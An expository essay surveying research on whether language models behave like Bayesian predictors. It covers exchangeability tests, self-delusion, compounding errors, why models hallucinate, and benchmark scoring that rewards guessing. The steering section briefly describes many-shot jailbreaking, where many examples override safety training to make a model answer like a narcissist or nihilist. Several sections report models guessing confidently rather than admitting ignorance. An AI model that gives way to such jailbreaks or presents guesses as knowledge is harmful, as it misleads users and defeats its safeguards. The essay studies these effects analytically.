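Suppose a model has seen $z_1, \dots, z_n$, written $z_{1:n}$. If its predictions are exchangeable, we can swap the next two observations:

$$p(Z_{n+1} = z, Z_{n+2} = w \mid z_{1:n}) = p(Z_{n+1} = w, Z_{n+2} = z \mid z_{1:n})$$

Summing both sides over $w$ gives

$$p(Z_{n+1} = z \mid z_{1:n}) = \sum_w p(Z_{n+1} = w \mid z_{1:n}) \; p(Z_{n+2} = z \mid z_{1:n}, w)$$

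To compute the right side, we sample the next observation from the model, add it to the prompt, forecast the one after it, and average the forecasts over all the samples. This average must equal the forecast the model would have made directly from the original prompt. Swapping observations further apart extends the result to any number of sampled observations. Statisticians call this the martingale property.

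After three reds and one black, the urn gives red with probability 2/3. An imagined red would raise this to 5/7 and an imagined black would lower it to 4/7. The average is 2/3 × 5/7 + 1/3 × 4/7, which is 2/3 again.

Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, illustrate the property with a drug trial that has results for 50 of its 100 patients. A company might have a language model fill in the missing results many times and average the outcomes. If the average forecast changes as the model fills in more patients' results, the model is treating data it made up as evidence. Falck and colleagues call this "introspective hallucination".

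The martingale property is weaker than exchangeability. For example, a forecaster might move its probability of heads 10% of the way towards 1 after each head and 10% of the way towards 0 after each tail. From a forecast $f$, the next forecast is $0.9f + 0.1$ with probability $f$ and $0.9f$ otherwise, so its average is $f$ and the martingale property holds. But the forecast still depends on the order of the tosses. Starting from 0.5, heads followed by tails leads to 0.495, and tails followed by heads leads to 0.505.

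### The martingale tests

Falck and colleagues tested models available by early 2024: Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B, two sizes of GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and, for some tasks, GPT-4. They put real data in the prompt, had each model generate many continuations, and compared them with continuations from a Bayesian reference model.

| Data | Observations given | Observations generated | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
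| Coin flips with 30%, 50% or 70% heads | 50 | 25 | Mostly consistent, with GPT-4 the main exception |
| The same coin flips | 50 | 100 | More frequent violations |
| Numbers from a normal distribution with mean −1 | 100 | 50 | Clear violations by every model except GPT-3.5 |
| Patients with or without a symptom and a disease | 80 | 40 | Violations by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 |

In the patient experiment, which used words instead of numbers, 70% of patients with the symptom had the disease, compared with 30% of those without it.

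Violations on long continuations are less informative than violations on short ones. If a model has a small probability $p$ of losing track of the task at each step, the probability that it does so at least once in $m$ steps is $1 - (1-p)^m$, which becomes large for long continuations. Falck and colleagues therefore relied mainly on short continuations.

Falck and colleagues also checked whether uncertainty falls at the right rate as a model sees more real data. The typical error in estimating a coin's bias is proportional to $1/\sqrt{n}$, so four times as many flips should halve it. They measured a model's uncertainty by how much the frequency of heads varied between its continuations. For Llama 2 7B and GPT-3.5, uncertainty fell too slowly, and GPT-3.5 was also overconfident when it had few flips. Mistral 7B and the largest GPT-3 came closer to the right rate. Falck and colleagues showed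 that these models did not treat such data as exchangeable. They concluded, more broadly, that they had falsified the hypothesis that in-context learning is Bayesian.

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *From Drift to Coherence*, applied the martingale test to multiple-choice questions. They asked a model to answer the same question repeatedly in one list, so that each answer depended on the earlier ones. With Llama 3.1 8B, the average probabilities drifted over roughly the first five answers and then settled. Starting the list with five answers that the model had given separately removed most of the drift. On commonsense questions, accuracy was 50.0% without these seed answers. With them it was 78.0%, the same as when the model answered directly.

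Kim and colleagues acknowledge that a stable average does not show that the model is coherent, because individual lists can move in opposite directions. A coherent model can also be badly calibrated. On the commonsense questions, the seed answers reduced drift but raised the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 13 to 20 percentage points.

### Wrong priors and a short memory

*Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian* (Gupta, Corona and colleagues, 2025) argues that models' errors come mainly from poor priors. Before seeing any flips, all the models tested favoured heads. Base models gave heads a probability of roughly 60–80% even when the prompt stated a different bias. Showing flips in the prompt had much more effect than stating the bias. Three flips improved the forecasts considerably, although some error remained after 100.

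A wrong prior can have a lasting effect. If a prior counts as much as ten flips with seven heads, the forecast after 100 flips with 20 heads is 27/110, or about 25%. But Gupta and colleagues also found that a prior alone did not explain the forecasts. In one experiment, the coin's bias changed from 75% to 25% heads after 50 flips. Bayesian updating that counts all flips equally fitted the models' forecasts poorly. A version that multiplies the old counts by a factor $\gamma$ before adding each new flip fitted much better. In a long sequence, the latest flip then has a weight of $1-\gamma$. The fitted values of $\gamma$ imply these weights:

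| Model | Base version | Instruction-tuned version |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 12% | 53% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 51% | 69% |
| Mistral 7B | 31% | 9% |

If a model puts a weight of 53% on the latest flip and that flip lands heads, the model gives heads a probability of at least 53% on the next flip, whatever came before. Gupta and colleagues write that instruction tuning generally shortens a model's memory of earlier flips, but Mistral is an exception.

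Forgetting old flips is sensible if the coin may have changed, as it had in this experiment, but it discards useful evidence if the coin is known to stay the same. Like the forecaster who moves 10% towards each outcome, a model that discounts old flips in this way satisfies the martingale property but not exchangeability. It could pass the tests on short continuations without being the Bayesian predictor that de Finetti's theorem describes.

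### What order effects cost

Chlon and colleagues accept that language models violate exchangeability and ask how much log loss this adds. Let $b$ be the Bayesian forecast for a set of examples, $q_g$ the model's forecast when the examples appear in order $g$, and $\bar{q}$ the average of the model's forecasts over all orders. Then

$$\mathbb{E}_g \, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(b \,\|\, q_g) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}(b \,\|\, \bar{q}) + J$$

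where $J$, which is never negative, is the extra loss from using one order instead of the average. Suppose the right forecast is 0.5, and the model gives 0.6 for one order and 0.4 for the other. The average is exactly right, so the first term is zero, and sensitivity to order costs 0.029 bits per prediction.

After 256 coin flips, Qwen2.5 14B had an excess loss of 0.011 bits per prediction, about half that of the 7B version. For sequences of four symbols, the excess loss was 0.022 bits for the 14B model and 0.039 for the 7B model. The approximation was worse on a harder task, in which the 7B model continued a list of number pairs related by a noisy linear rule. After 100 pairs, its prediction of the next digit was still 0.13 bits from the Bayesian prediction.

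After four flips, the 7B model's forecast, averaged over orders, was 0.011 bits from the Bayesian forecast and about 0.145 bits from the observed frequency of heads. This suggests that the model was not simply using the observed frequency as its forecast, a method that might otherwise explain its good forecasts equally well. The two methods nearly agree after 256 flips, but after four the observed frequency may be 100% heads, while a Bayesian predictor still allows for tails.

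The effect of order varies by task and model. On MMLU exam questions, averaging over 16 orders of the demonstrations lowered the log loss by only 0.003 bits per question and did not significantly change accuracy. When the prompt contained 3 to 60 passages of evidence in arbitrary order, averaging over orders lowered the log loss by 0.15 bits per token for Qwen2.5 7B and 0.014 for Llama 3.1 8B.

These results are compatible with those of Falck and colleagues. Chlon and colleagues show that a model can come close to the Bayesian forecast for the next observation after real data. Falck and colleagues show that the model's forecasts are not consistent with a single exchangeable distribution, which matters most when the model continues from its own output. For a fair coin, forecasting heads at 51% instead of 50% raises the expected loss by about 0.0003 bits per toss. But if the forecast rose on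 average by one percentage point with every toss the model generated, it would move from 50% to 80% in 30 tosses.

### Predicting a change of behaviour

Even an approximate Bayesian description can predict what a model will do. In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) gave Llama 3.1 8B Instruct prompts with up to 128 example exchanges. In each exchange, the assistant answered a yes-or-no question as someone with a certain personality or outlook would, such as a narcissist or a moral nihilist. With enough examples, the model began to answer the same way.

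They describe this as competition between two concepts, the new personality and everything else. With $N$ examples, the natural logarithm of the odds in favour of the new personality is

$$b + \gamma N^{1-\alpha} + a\,m$$

Here $b$ is the prior log odds, and the second term is the evidence from the examples. The third term is the effect of activation steering, in which researchers add a vector of strength $m$ to the network's internal activations. With $b = -6$, $\gamma = 1$, $\alpha = 0.5$ and no steering, the formula gives:

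| Examples | Log odds | Probability of the new behaviour |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | −4 | 0.02 |
| 16 | −2 | 0.12 |
| 36 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 64 | 2 | 0.88 |
| 100 | 4 | 0.98 |

Most of the change in behaviour happens between 16 and 64 examples. Steering that adds 2 to the log odds lowers the halfway point from 36 examples to 16.

Bigelow and colleagues fitted the four constants to the model's average behaviour. For steering strengths they left out of the fit, the predicted and observed probabilities had a correlation of 0.98. The predicted and observed halfway points had a correlation of 0.97. Such predictions could help developers anticipate many-shot jailbreaking, in which a long series of examples overcomes a model's safety training.

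Under Bayes' rule, independent and equally informative examples should add evidence in proportion to $N$, which means $\alpha = 0$. The formula departs from the rule only in allowing a positive $\alpha$, which makes each further example count for less. The experiments covered only choices between two concepts, and the formula describes averages over many prompts better than single responses.

### When a model supplies its own evidence

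A model that makes exact Bayesian predictions of coin tosses, with a uniform prior on the coin's bias, first gives heads a probability of 1/2. If it samples a toss and gets heads, its next forecast is 2/3, and after a second heads it is 3/4. The model's own samples have changed its forecast, although no coin was tossed. Averaged over the first sample, the next forecast is still 1/2, because tails was equally likely and would have led to 1/3. But each run settles on its own value, which is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, so the martingale property doesn't stop a model's own output from shifting its forecasts within a single conversation.

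Whether this is a mistake depends on the request. If the user wants an invented record of tosses from a coin of unknown bias, the model should update, since real records of such coins often contain mostly heads or mostly tails. But if the user is asking about an actual coin, the invented toss provides no evidence about it. Madden (2025), in *Evaluating the Use of Large Language Models as Synthetic Social Agents*, concludes that researchers who simulate survey respondents should generate each respondent independently and keep earlier outputs out of the prompt.

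The urn and the coin produce records with the same distribution, so a model trained on either gives red a probability of 2/3 after one red result. Now suppose someone chooses the first result. If they deliberately pick a red ball from the urn and return it with another red one, the next draw is red with probability 2/3. If they lay the coin down with its red side up, they learn nothing about its bias, and the next toss is red with probability 1/2. Observing red therefore changes the forecast equally in both cases, but setting the result to red changes it only for the urn. Researchers write the probability of $y$ after setting $x$ as $p(y \mid \mathrm{do}(x))$, to distinguish it from $p(y \mid x)$, the probability after observing $x$.

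### Self-delusion and its remedy

Next-token training teaches a model to treat every earlier token as observed, including tokens the model sampled itself. Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, call the resulting errors self-delusions. In their simplest example, one of two boxes contains a prize and the other a frog. A model learns from recordings of an expert who knows where the prize is and always opens that box. The model doesn't know where the prize is, so it opens a box at random. It then predicts a prize with certainty, because the opened box always contained the prize in the recordings, but the true probability is 1/2.

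The cause is a hidden variable, the prize's location, which influenced the expert's choice but not the model's. Let $\theta$ be the hidden variable, $a$ the action and $o$ the result. Ordinary conditioning gives

$$p(\theta \mid a, o) \propto p(\theta) \; p(a \mid \theta) \; p(o \mid \theta, a)$$

If the model chose the action itself without knowing $\theta$, the factor $p(a \mid \theta)$ has to go:

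$$p(\theta \mid \mathrm{do}(a), o) \propto p(\theta) \; p(o \mid \theta, a)$$

The model can still learn from what happened after its action, but not from having taken it.

A second example shows how a delusion can survive contrary evidence. There are five slot machines, and the best one pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert chooses the best machine with probability 0.6 and each of the others with probability 0.1. After one play on a machine, the odds that it is the best, compared with any particular rival, change by these factors:

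| Treatment of the model's own choice | Payout | No payout |
| --- | --- | --- |
| As an observation | × 18 | × 2 |
| As set by the model | × 3 | × 1/3 |

If the model counts its own choice as evidence, even a losing play doubles the odds in favour of the machine it chose. Ortega and colleagues show three runs of a model that does this. In one of them, the model played the same wrong machine almost every time and won only 5 of 20 plays. In all three runs where the model correctly did not count its choices as evidence, it had moved to the best machine by the end.

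Something similar can happen in conversation. People who write that cheeseburgers are on a menu have usually seen the menu, so in the corpus the sentence is good evidence about the menu. When a model writes the sentence without having seen the menu, it is not evidence, but the model may still rely on it in later predictions. The effect is small if the prompt already settles the hidden facts, for example by including the menu. In a self-contained story, the sentence can't misrepresent a real menu because there isn't one.

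Ortega and colleagues propose a remedy called "counterfactual teaching". During training, the model chooses an action and has to continue from it. An expert who knows the hidden facts then reveals what they would have done at that point, and the loss is the negative log of the probability the model gave to the expert's action. This teaches the model to predict the expert without treating its own past actions as the expert's. The method requires an expert who can respond to whatever the model does, but recorded text shows only what people did after their own earlier words. Ortega and colleagues left open how a model could learn to treat its own actions correctly from recordings alone.

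*Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (2024) describes a related problem that can arise when a user asks for a good outcome. In chess games between mostly weak players, giving up the queen is usually a blunder, so it tends to precede a loss. A model trained on these games and choosing moves that tend to precede a win would avoid giving up the queen, even in positions where a strong player would do so and win.

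### Do small errors ruin long answers?

If a model has a 1% chance of error at each step, its chance of completing 100 steps without an error is $0.99^{100}$, or 37%. The chance of at least one error is 63%, and it approaches 100% as the answer gets longer. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) traces this argument to Yann LeCun and to Dziri and colleagues, and notes that people have used it to predict a hard limit on models that write one token at a time.

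The calculation assumes that errors are independent, that their rate stays constant, and that the model never corrects them. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) points out that even under these assumptions, a small gain in accuracy per step can greatly increase the number of steps a model can complete. If each step succeeds with probability $p$, the model can complete about $\ln s / \ln p$ steps with probability $s$. For an even chance of success, that is 69 steps at 99% accuracy and 693 at 99.9%.

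If errors are not independent, an average error rate of 1% per token does not determine how many answers are free of errors. The share could be 99%, if one answer in a hundred is wrong at every token and the rest are perfect, or zero, if every answer contains exactly one error. *Beyond Exponential Decay* argues that errors occur mainly at a few decisive tokens. That alone does not make an answer more likely to be correct, since ten decisive tokens with independent 10% error rates still give a success rate of only 35%. The paper also proposes that the number of decisive tokens grows more slowly than the text, which would make long answers more reliable.

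A model that fits the corpus exactly has no such problem, because text sampled from it has the same distribution as the corpus at any length. But a divergence of only 0.001 bits per token adds up to one bit over 1,000 tokens. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (2025) reports that the entropy of each next token rises as real models generate longer texts, whereas it stays stable in human text. On two of the datasets, larger models drifted about as fast as smaller ones. *Calibration, Entropy Rates, and Memory in Language Models* (2019) had found the same drift in GPT-2.

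Theory gives a more favourable picture than the simple argument. In imitation learning, a system learns to act from recordings of an expert. If each step has error rate $\varepsilon$ and one error spoils all later steps, the expected number of spoiled steps over $H$ steps is about $\varepsilon H^2/2$, so a task ten times as long costs a hundred times as much. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, show that the growth can be much slower when the system trains with log loss. For an expert who always acts the same way in the same situation, the expected shortfall is at most of the order of

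$$\frac{R \log |\Pi|}{n}$$

where $R$ is the largest possible total reward, $|\Pi|$ is the number of strategies the system could learn, and $n$ is the number of recordings. The length $H$ does not appear. Longer recordings contain more steps to learn from, so the error rate per step falls as the task gets longer. The result requires that the expert's strategy is among those the system can learn, that the same strategy applies at every step, and that training finds the best fit. The path-finding experiments show that the last condition can fail. In experiments with generated text, Foster and colleagues found that performance was largely independent of length, though less clearly than in other tasks.

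#### Errors that lead to more errors

The data generation view predicts that a model is more likely to make an error after it has already made one. Suppose that 95% of worked calculations come from careful writers, who make an error in 1% of steps, and 5% from careless ones, who make an error in 20%. An exact predictor starts with an error rate of 1.95%. After one error in the text, the probability that the writer is careless is 51%, so the error rate rises to 10.7%. The same increase would follow an error in the model's own earlier output.

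Sinha and colleagues found this effect, which they call self-conditioning. They gave Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models a table of words and numbers. In each turn, the model had to look up a word and add its number to a running total, without writing out any reasoning. Most models were almost perfect on the first turn, but even Qwen3 32B had made a mistake in more than half of its runs within 15 turns. The researchers then replaced the model's past answers to control how many errors the history contained. With an error-free history, accuracy was still lower at turn 100 than at the start, so length alone reduces accuracy somewhat. Accuracy fell further as they added more errors to the history, and larger models were no less affected.

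Exact Bayesian inference does not account for everything in the running-total experiment, because average accuracy fell as the turns went on. In the example with careful and careless writers, errors cluster in some runs, but by the martingale property the average error rate at step 100 is still 1.95%. The clustering makes perfect runs more common, since 35% of runs have no error in 100 steps, compared with 14% if errors were independent at the same rate. The models in the running-total task must therefore have overreacted to their own errors, become less accurate as the text grew longer, or both. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) describes such an overreaction with a simple formula but does not fit it to data. If each earlier error adds 2 percentage points to the error rate, a rate of 1% at the first step grows to about 7% by step 100.

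#### Errors that the model corrects

If a model catches half of its errors before they do damage, its chance of completing 100 steps rises from 37% to 61%, and if it catches nine in ten, the chance rises to 90%. How much correction helps also depends on the task. Foster and colleagues define a recoverability parameter as the most harm a single wrong action can do if the expert takes over afterwards. An awkward sentence in an essay does little harm, but a wrong sign early in a calculation can spoil the result.

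Evidence on self-correction is mixed for models without special training in reasoning. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) cites a 2025 finding by Laban and colleagues that models do not recover after taking a wrong turn in a conversation. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) tested three models, including GPT-3.5, on arithmetic word problems. The most accurate model corrected only 17% of its errors when it reviewed its answers, and the other two corrected 1.6 to 1.7 times that share. The paper suggests that stronger models' errors are harder to fix, but the strongest model it tested made only 30 errors.

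*Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (2025) inserted errors into models' written reasoning and let the models continue. All the models, from 7 to 671 billion weights, sometimes corrected the errors. But only DeepSeek-R1, a model trained with reinforcement learning to reason at length, avoided a substantial loss of accuracy.

Sinha and colleagues likewise found that past mistakes did not affect models trained to reason before answering. Such models also completed far more steps in a single turn. DeepSeek-V3 failed at four steps when it had to answer immediately, while R1 completed more than 100 and GPT-5 more than 2,100. A model that works out each step afresh has less need to rely on its earlier answers as evidence of what comes next.

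## What the view predicts about accuracy and false statements, before and after further training

If pre-training fits a model to the distribution of its corpus, the model should produce common text more accurately than rare text, even in tasks with only one correct answer. A well-fitted model will also state some falsehoods. Both predictions are about base models. Most people use models that have also had post-training, and the predictions apply to those models only if the sixth premise holds, that post-training leaves the fitted distribution recognisable.

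### Accuracy and the probability of the answer

A shift cipher replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places later in the alphabet. With a shift of 13, known as rot-13, "Stay here!" becomes "Fgnl urer!". Decoding is mechanical, so it should make no difference whether the hidden message is an ordinary sentence or a strange one. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped*, predicted that it would make a difference to a language model. Their argument, which they first published in 2023, starts from Bayes' rule:

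$$P(\text{output} \mid \text{input}) \propto P(\text{input} \mid \text{output}) \; P(\text{output})$$

For a cipher, the first factor on the right should be zero for every output except the correct one, so the second factor should have no effect. But a trained network's estimates are never that exact. In one test, the correct decoding was a sentence about names that "were chanted for security reasons", and GPT-4 wrote "changed" instead. Suppose a network assigns the coded text a probability of 0.5 given the sentence with "chanted" and 0.05 given the one with "changed", though the second number should be zero. The correct sentence then gets 91% of the probability if the two sentences are equally common, but 9% if the one with "changed" is 100 times as common.

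The same reasoning also predicts lower accuracy on rare tasks, because a network has seen few examples of them and so estimates the first factor less well. Rare inputs should also lower accuracy, but less often, because networks usually handle new inputs well if they resemble familiar ones.

McCoy and colleagues tested GPT-4 and four other models from 2023 and 2024 on 11 tasks. These are some of GPT-4's accuracies:

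| Task | What varied | Probable or common | Improbable or rare |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Decoding rot-13 | Answer | 51% | 13% |
| Reversing the words of a text | Answer | 97% | 53% |
| Swapping each article with the word before it | Answer | 83% | 2% |
| Encoding in rot-13 | Input | 21% | 11% |
| Translating into Pig Latin | Variant of the task | 42% | 23% |

The improbable texts were sentences with unusual words in shuffled order. In a large collection of web pages, the most common cipher shifts are 1, 3 and 13. GPT-4 decoded at least half of the messages for each of these, but fewer than 3% for any other shift. A general decoding procedure would work equally well for all 25 shifts. Claude 3 did well on some rare shifts too, so it may have learned something more general, but its accuracy still peaked at 13. When GPT-4 failed on a rare shift, it often produced famous text. For example,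 it decoded a message about a university professor as Hamlet's "To be or not to be". One would expect this if the input gave the model almost no usable evidence, leaving only the prior.

As predicted, the probability of the input usually had little effect on accuracy. The exception was a task that asked for public figures' birthdays, where all the models did much better on more probable inputs. Nobody can work out a birthday from a name, so a model must have learned it in training.

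These experiments support the predictions, but they do not show that next-token pre-training caused the results. All five models had also gone through post-training, and McCoy and colleagues only conjecture that pre-training shaped them more, because it lasts much longer. They also note that any system that models the distribution of text would probably favour common outputs, and that any system that learns statistically would probably do better on common tasks.

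### The same tests on a reasoning model

OpenAI's o1 was an early model trained with reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) tested a preview version on some of the same tasks. Its accuracy at decoding ciphers still depended on how probable the answer was, ranging from 47% for the least probable messages to 92% for the most probable.

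The effect of task frequency was much smaller. The older models were far better at forming acronyms from the first letters of words than from the second letters, but o1 scored 100% and 99.9% respectively. Because scores this close to the maximum could hide a remaining effect, the researchers made two tasks harder. When all the words in a list began with "i", o1 was substantially better at sorting them in alphabetical order than in reverse. It also decoded rot-13 better than rot-12 when the messages were less probable, though not when they were ordinary sentences. It used far more reasoning tokens on second-letter acronyms than on first-letter ones, despite almost equal accuracy.

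Bayes' rule suggests why reasoning would help. If a model works through a cipher letter by letter, each step adds evidence about the answer, so the prior matters less. Running a program would remove almost all the uncertainty, and McCoy and colleagues report informally that GPT-4 did much better on their tasks when it could execute code. Much stronger models have replaced the preview of o1, which dates from September 2024, so its accuracies don't show how accurate current models are. Detecting the effect in a newer model would require tasks hard enough that the model still makes errors.

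### Why a good fit produces false statements

For many questions, the corpus contains too little information for a model to learn the answer. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that a base model will then produce plausible falsehoods, usually called hallucinations, even if every statement in its training data is true.

They compare generating text with an easier task, telling valid statements from errors. Let $V$ be the set of valid plausible texts and $E$ the set of plausible texts that contain an error. Write $p$ for the corpus distribution, which gives errors probability zero, and $q$ for the model's distribution. We can turn the model into a classifier by accepting a text as valid if $q(x) > 1/|E|$. Let $A$ be the set of accepted texts. We test the classifier on a mixture in which half the texts come from the corpus and half are errors chosen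 at random. Its misclassification rate is

$$m = \tfrac{1}{2} \, p(\text{not } A) + \tfrac{1}{2} \, \frac{|E \cap A|}{|E|}$$

The proof bounds the two terms separately:

- Each accepted error has a probability above $1/|E|$ under the model, so $|E \cap A|/|E|$ is at most $q(E \cap A)$.
- Let $\delta$ be the difference between $q(A)$ and $p(A)$, ignoring its sign. Then $p(\text{not } A)$ is at most $q(\text{not } A) + \delta$. The rejected texts consist of errors and valid texts, and each rejected valid text has a probability of at most $1/|E|$, so together the valid ones contribute at most $|V|/|E|$.

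Adding the two bounds gives a lower limit on how often the model generates errors:

$$q(E) \ge 2m - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

Suppose a person's birthday never appears in the training data, and the model must name one of 365 dates. The data doesn't favour any date, so the model gives each a probability of 1/365. This is below the threshold of 1/364, so the classifier rejects every date, including the right one, and $m$ is 1/2. Since $A$ is empty, $\delta$ is zero. The bound is then 1 − 1/364, or 99.725%, and the true error rate is 364/365, or 99.726%.

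The quantity $\delta$ measures calibration by comparing how much probability the model and the corpus give to the texts to which the model assigns high probability. Pre-training tends to make $\delta$ small because it is the slope of the log loss when one scales the probabilities of those texts up or down together. If the slope is not zero, some rescaling would lower the loss, and a flexible enough network should learn that rescaling.

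A model can avoid errors only if $\delta$ is large or the valid texts are easy to recognise. A model that always replies "I don't know" makes no errors, but it fits the corpus very poorly. A model that matched $p$ exactly would also make no errors, since the argument assumes an error-free corpus, but it would need an impractical amount of training data. Real corpora contain errors, and a model that reproduces typical answers will repeat some of them.

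### Facts that appear only once

Kalai and colleagues use an idea from Alan Turing to estimate how often a base model will lack a fact. In a corpus of ten statements about birthdays, five might be about Einstein, three about Curie, and two about people who each appear only once. If one statement is removed at random, there is a 2/10 chance that it is about someone who does not appear in the other nine. The share of statements about people who appear only once is therefore an estimate of the chance that the next statement will be about someone new.

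The writer of an obituary normally knows the person's birthday and states it. A model that fits the corpus will therefore give a date for an unfamiliar person about as often as writers do, although it lacks the writer's information. If 20% of birthday statements concern people who appear only once, the model should give a wrong date in at least about 20% of cases, assuming that questions mention people as often as the corpus does. If the questions covered every person equally, the rate could be much higher.

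The exact theorem subtracts some terms from this figure. With $s$ for the share of statements that appear once, and $N$ for the number of statements in the training data, the error rate for birthdays is, with 99% probability, at least

$$s - \frac{2}{364} - \frac{35 + 6 \ln N}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta$$

For $s = 0.2$ and perfect calibration, this gives:

| Birthday statements in training | Guaranteed error rate |
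| --- | --- |
| 10,000 | No guarantee |
| 1 million | 7.7% |
| 100 million | 18.0% |

The bound is close to the best possible for large corpora. Kalai and colleagues also prove that some calibrated model has an error rate of at most about 20.1% in the last case.

On the data generation view, the model has inferred the right kind of generator, someone writing an obituary or a biography, but lacks a fact that the real writer knew. Its best prediction is therefore to spread probability evenly over the dates. The false statement appears only when someone generates text from that prediction.

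### How far the argument reaches

The theorem for birthdays treats facts as arbitrary, so knowing some doesn't help predict others. This describes birthdays well, but many other facts follow patterns. For example, a person's name gives some evidence about their nationality. The general inequality still applies to such facts, but the misclassification rate is lower, so the minimum error rate it guarantees is also lower.

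The error rate also depends on how people generate text from the model. Suppose the corpus would contain "I don't know" 5% of the time and a date 95% of the time. Sampling from the model then gives a wrong date in almost 95% of cases. But each date has a probability of only 0.26%, so the most probable reply is "I don't know". A model that picks the most probable token at each step might still begin with the name of a month, since an average month has a probability of 7.9%. Choosing the most probable reply or the most probable token changes the distribution and makes $\delta$ larger, so the bound does not rule out fewer errors under either method.

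The papers also differ on what counts as false. *Innovation* (2026) examines the framework from an earlier paper by Kalai and Santosh Vempala, which defines a fact as any statement that the document distribution could produce. Under this definition, a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates whenever it produces a statement absent from Wikipedia, even if the statement is true. The 2025 paper lets the researcher decide which texts are errors, but it still assumes that the training data contains none.

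Kalai and colleagues conclude that a calibrated base model will make errors, and that a model that avoids them must depart from the corpus distribution. Post-training can produce that departure. They do not claim that all language models must hallucinate, since a program that answers a fixed list of questions from a database and otherwise says "I don't know" would never do so.

### Scoring that rewards guessing

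Even if post-training can reduce false statements, deployed models still make them. Kalai and colleagues attribute this to the tests developers use to judge their models. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess with even a 1% chance of being right has a higher expected score than admitting ignorance. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined scored answers this way.

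They propose that tests state a confidence target $t$ in the instructions and deduct $t/(1-t)$ points for each wrong answer. If a model's answer is right with probability $c$, its expected score is

$$c - (1 - c)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

which is positive only if $c$ is greater than $t$. With $t = 0.9$, a wrong answer costs nine points. An answer with an 80% chance of being right would lose one point on average, so the model does better to decline.

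The incentive exists under this kind of scoring, but Kalai and colleagues did not train models under different scoring rules to measure how much it matters. Post-training also changes models in other ways. Kalai and colleagues reproduce a graph from OpenAI in which GPT-4 is well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards. They also cite several post-training methods that have reduced false statements, including common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. They acknowledge that "right", "wrong" and "I don't know" are crude categories, because an answer can also be vague, partly wrong or qualified.

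### How often current models guess

*AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), a test from the evaluation firm Artificial Analysis, shows how much deployed models differ. Its questions cover subjects such as law, health and software engineering. Its "hallucination rate" measures how often a model guesses wrongly instead of admitting that it doesn't know. The rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of all responses that were not correct, including partial answers and refusals.

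Google's Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest guessing rate, 4%, and Gemini 4 Carbon had 11%. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, 68%. Its net score, the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, was 46, so it must have answered about 22% of the questions wrongly. Its guessing rate was therefore about 69%, the share of wrong answers among the 32% of its responses that were not correct.

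The same calculation for Gemini 4 Carbon, which had a net score of 54, gives about 59% correct and 5% wrong. Claude Fable 5.1 gave about nine more correct answers per 100 questions, but also about 17 more wrong ones. If the two models knew exactly the same facts, only about 35% of Claude Fable 5.1's additional answers would have been right. They know different facts, so this figure is only a rough guide. The comparison illustrates the disagreement about scoring, because Claude Fable 5.1 ranks higher on accuracy but lower when a point is deducted for each wrong answer.

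All these models began with next-token prediction, and a base model calibrated to ordinary text would rarely decline to answer, so pre-training alone seems to determine little about how often a deployed model guesses. It has more influence on which facts a model can supply. The comparison cannot properly separate the effects of pre-training and post-training because it leaves out the models' base versions, which may already have differed. Comparing versions of one model would be better. According to The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index*, the guessing rate fell by 38 percentage points between Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro. If the two share a base model, post-training caused nearly all of that drop.

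Low rates also count against a strong version of the claim about scoring, because Google reduced guessing even though most well-known tests still rewarded it. Some scoring has also changed. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the firm's combined index of model ability now gives accuracy on this test a weight of 10% and avoiding wrong guesses a separate weight of 5%. If a model answers half the questions correctly and declines the rest, one more guess raises its total under these weights only if the guess is more than 50% likely to be right.

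### Whether reinforcement learning adds abilities

Post-training changes how often a model declines to answer. It is less clear whether post-training gives the model abilities the base model lacked. Researchers have studied this question mostly for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks each answer to a mathematics or coding problem and training makes the responses that pass more likely.

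One can compare a model before and after such training by letting both try each problem many times. The measure pass@$k$ is the share of problems that a model solves at least once in $k$ attempts. Suppose that a base model solves problem A in 10% of attempts and problem B in 2%, and that training raises the first figure to 80% and lowers the second to zero. The average over the two problems is then:

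| Attempts | Base model | After training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 6% | 40% |
| 8 | 36% | 50% |
| 16 | 55% | 50% |
| 128 | 96% | 50% |

The trained model is far better if it has one attempt, but the base model can solve more problems if it has many.

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports this pattern in several model families on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models were ahead at first, in some cases by nearly 30%, but the base models overtook them after tens or hundreds of attempts. On one set of mathematics problems, a base model with 32 billion weights was about 9% ahead after 128 attempts.

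With so many attempts, a model could reach a correct number by luck, so the researchers read the written reasoning for the hardest problems each model had solved in a collection of school mathematics. The base model had at least one correct line of reasoning for 24 of 25 such problems, compared with 23 of 25 for the trained model. Luck is also unlikely to explain the programming results, since a program has to pass a whole set of tests. Yue and colleagues concluded that the training made existing solutions more likely without adding new ones. Training on a stronger model's written solutions did extend what the student model could solve.

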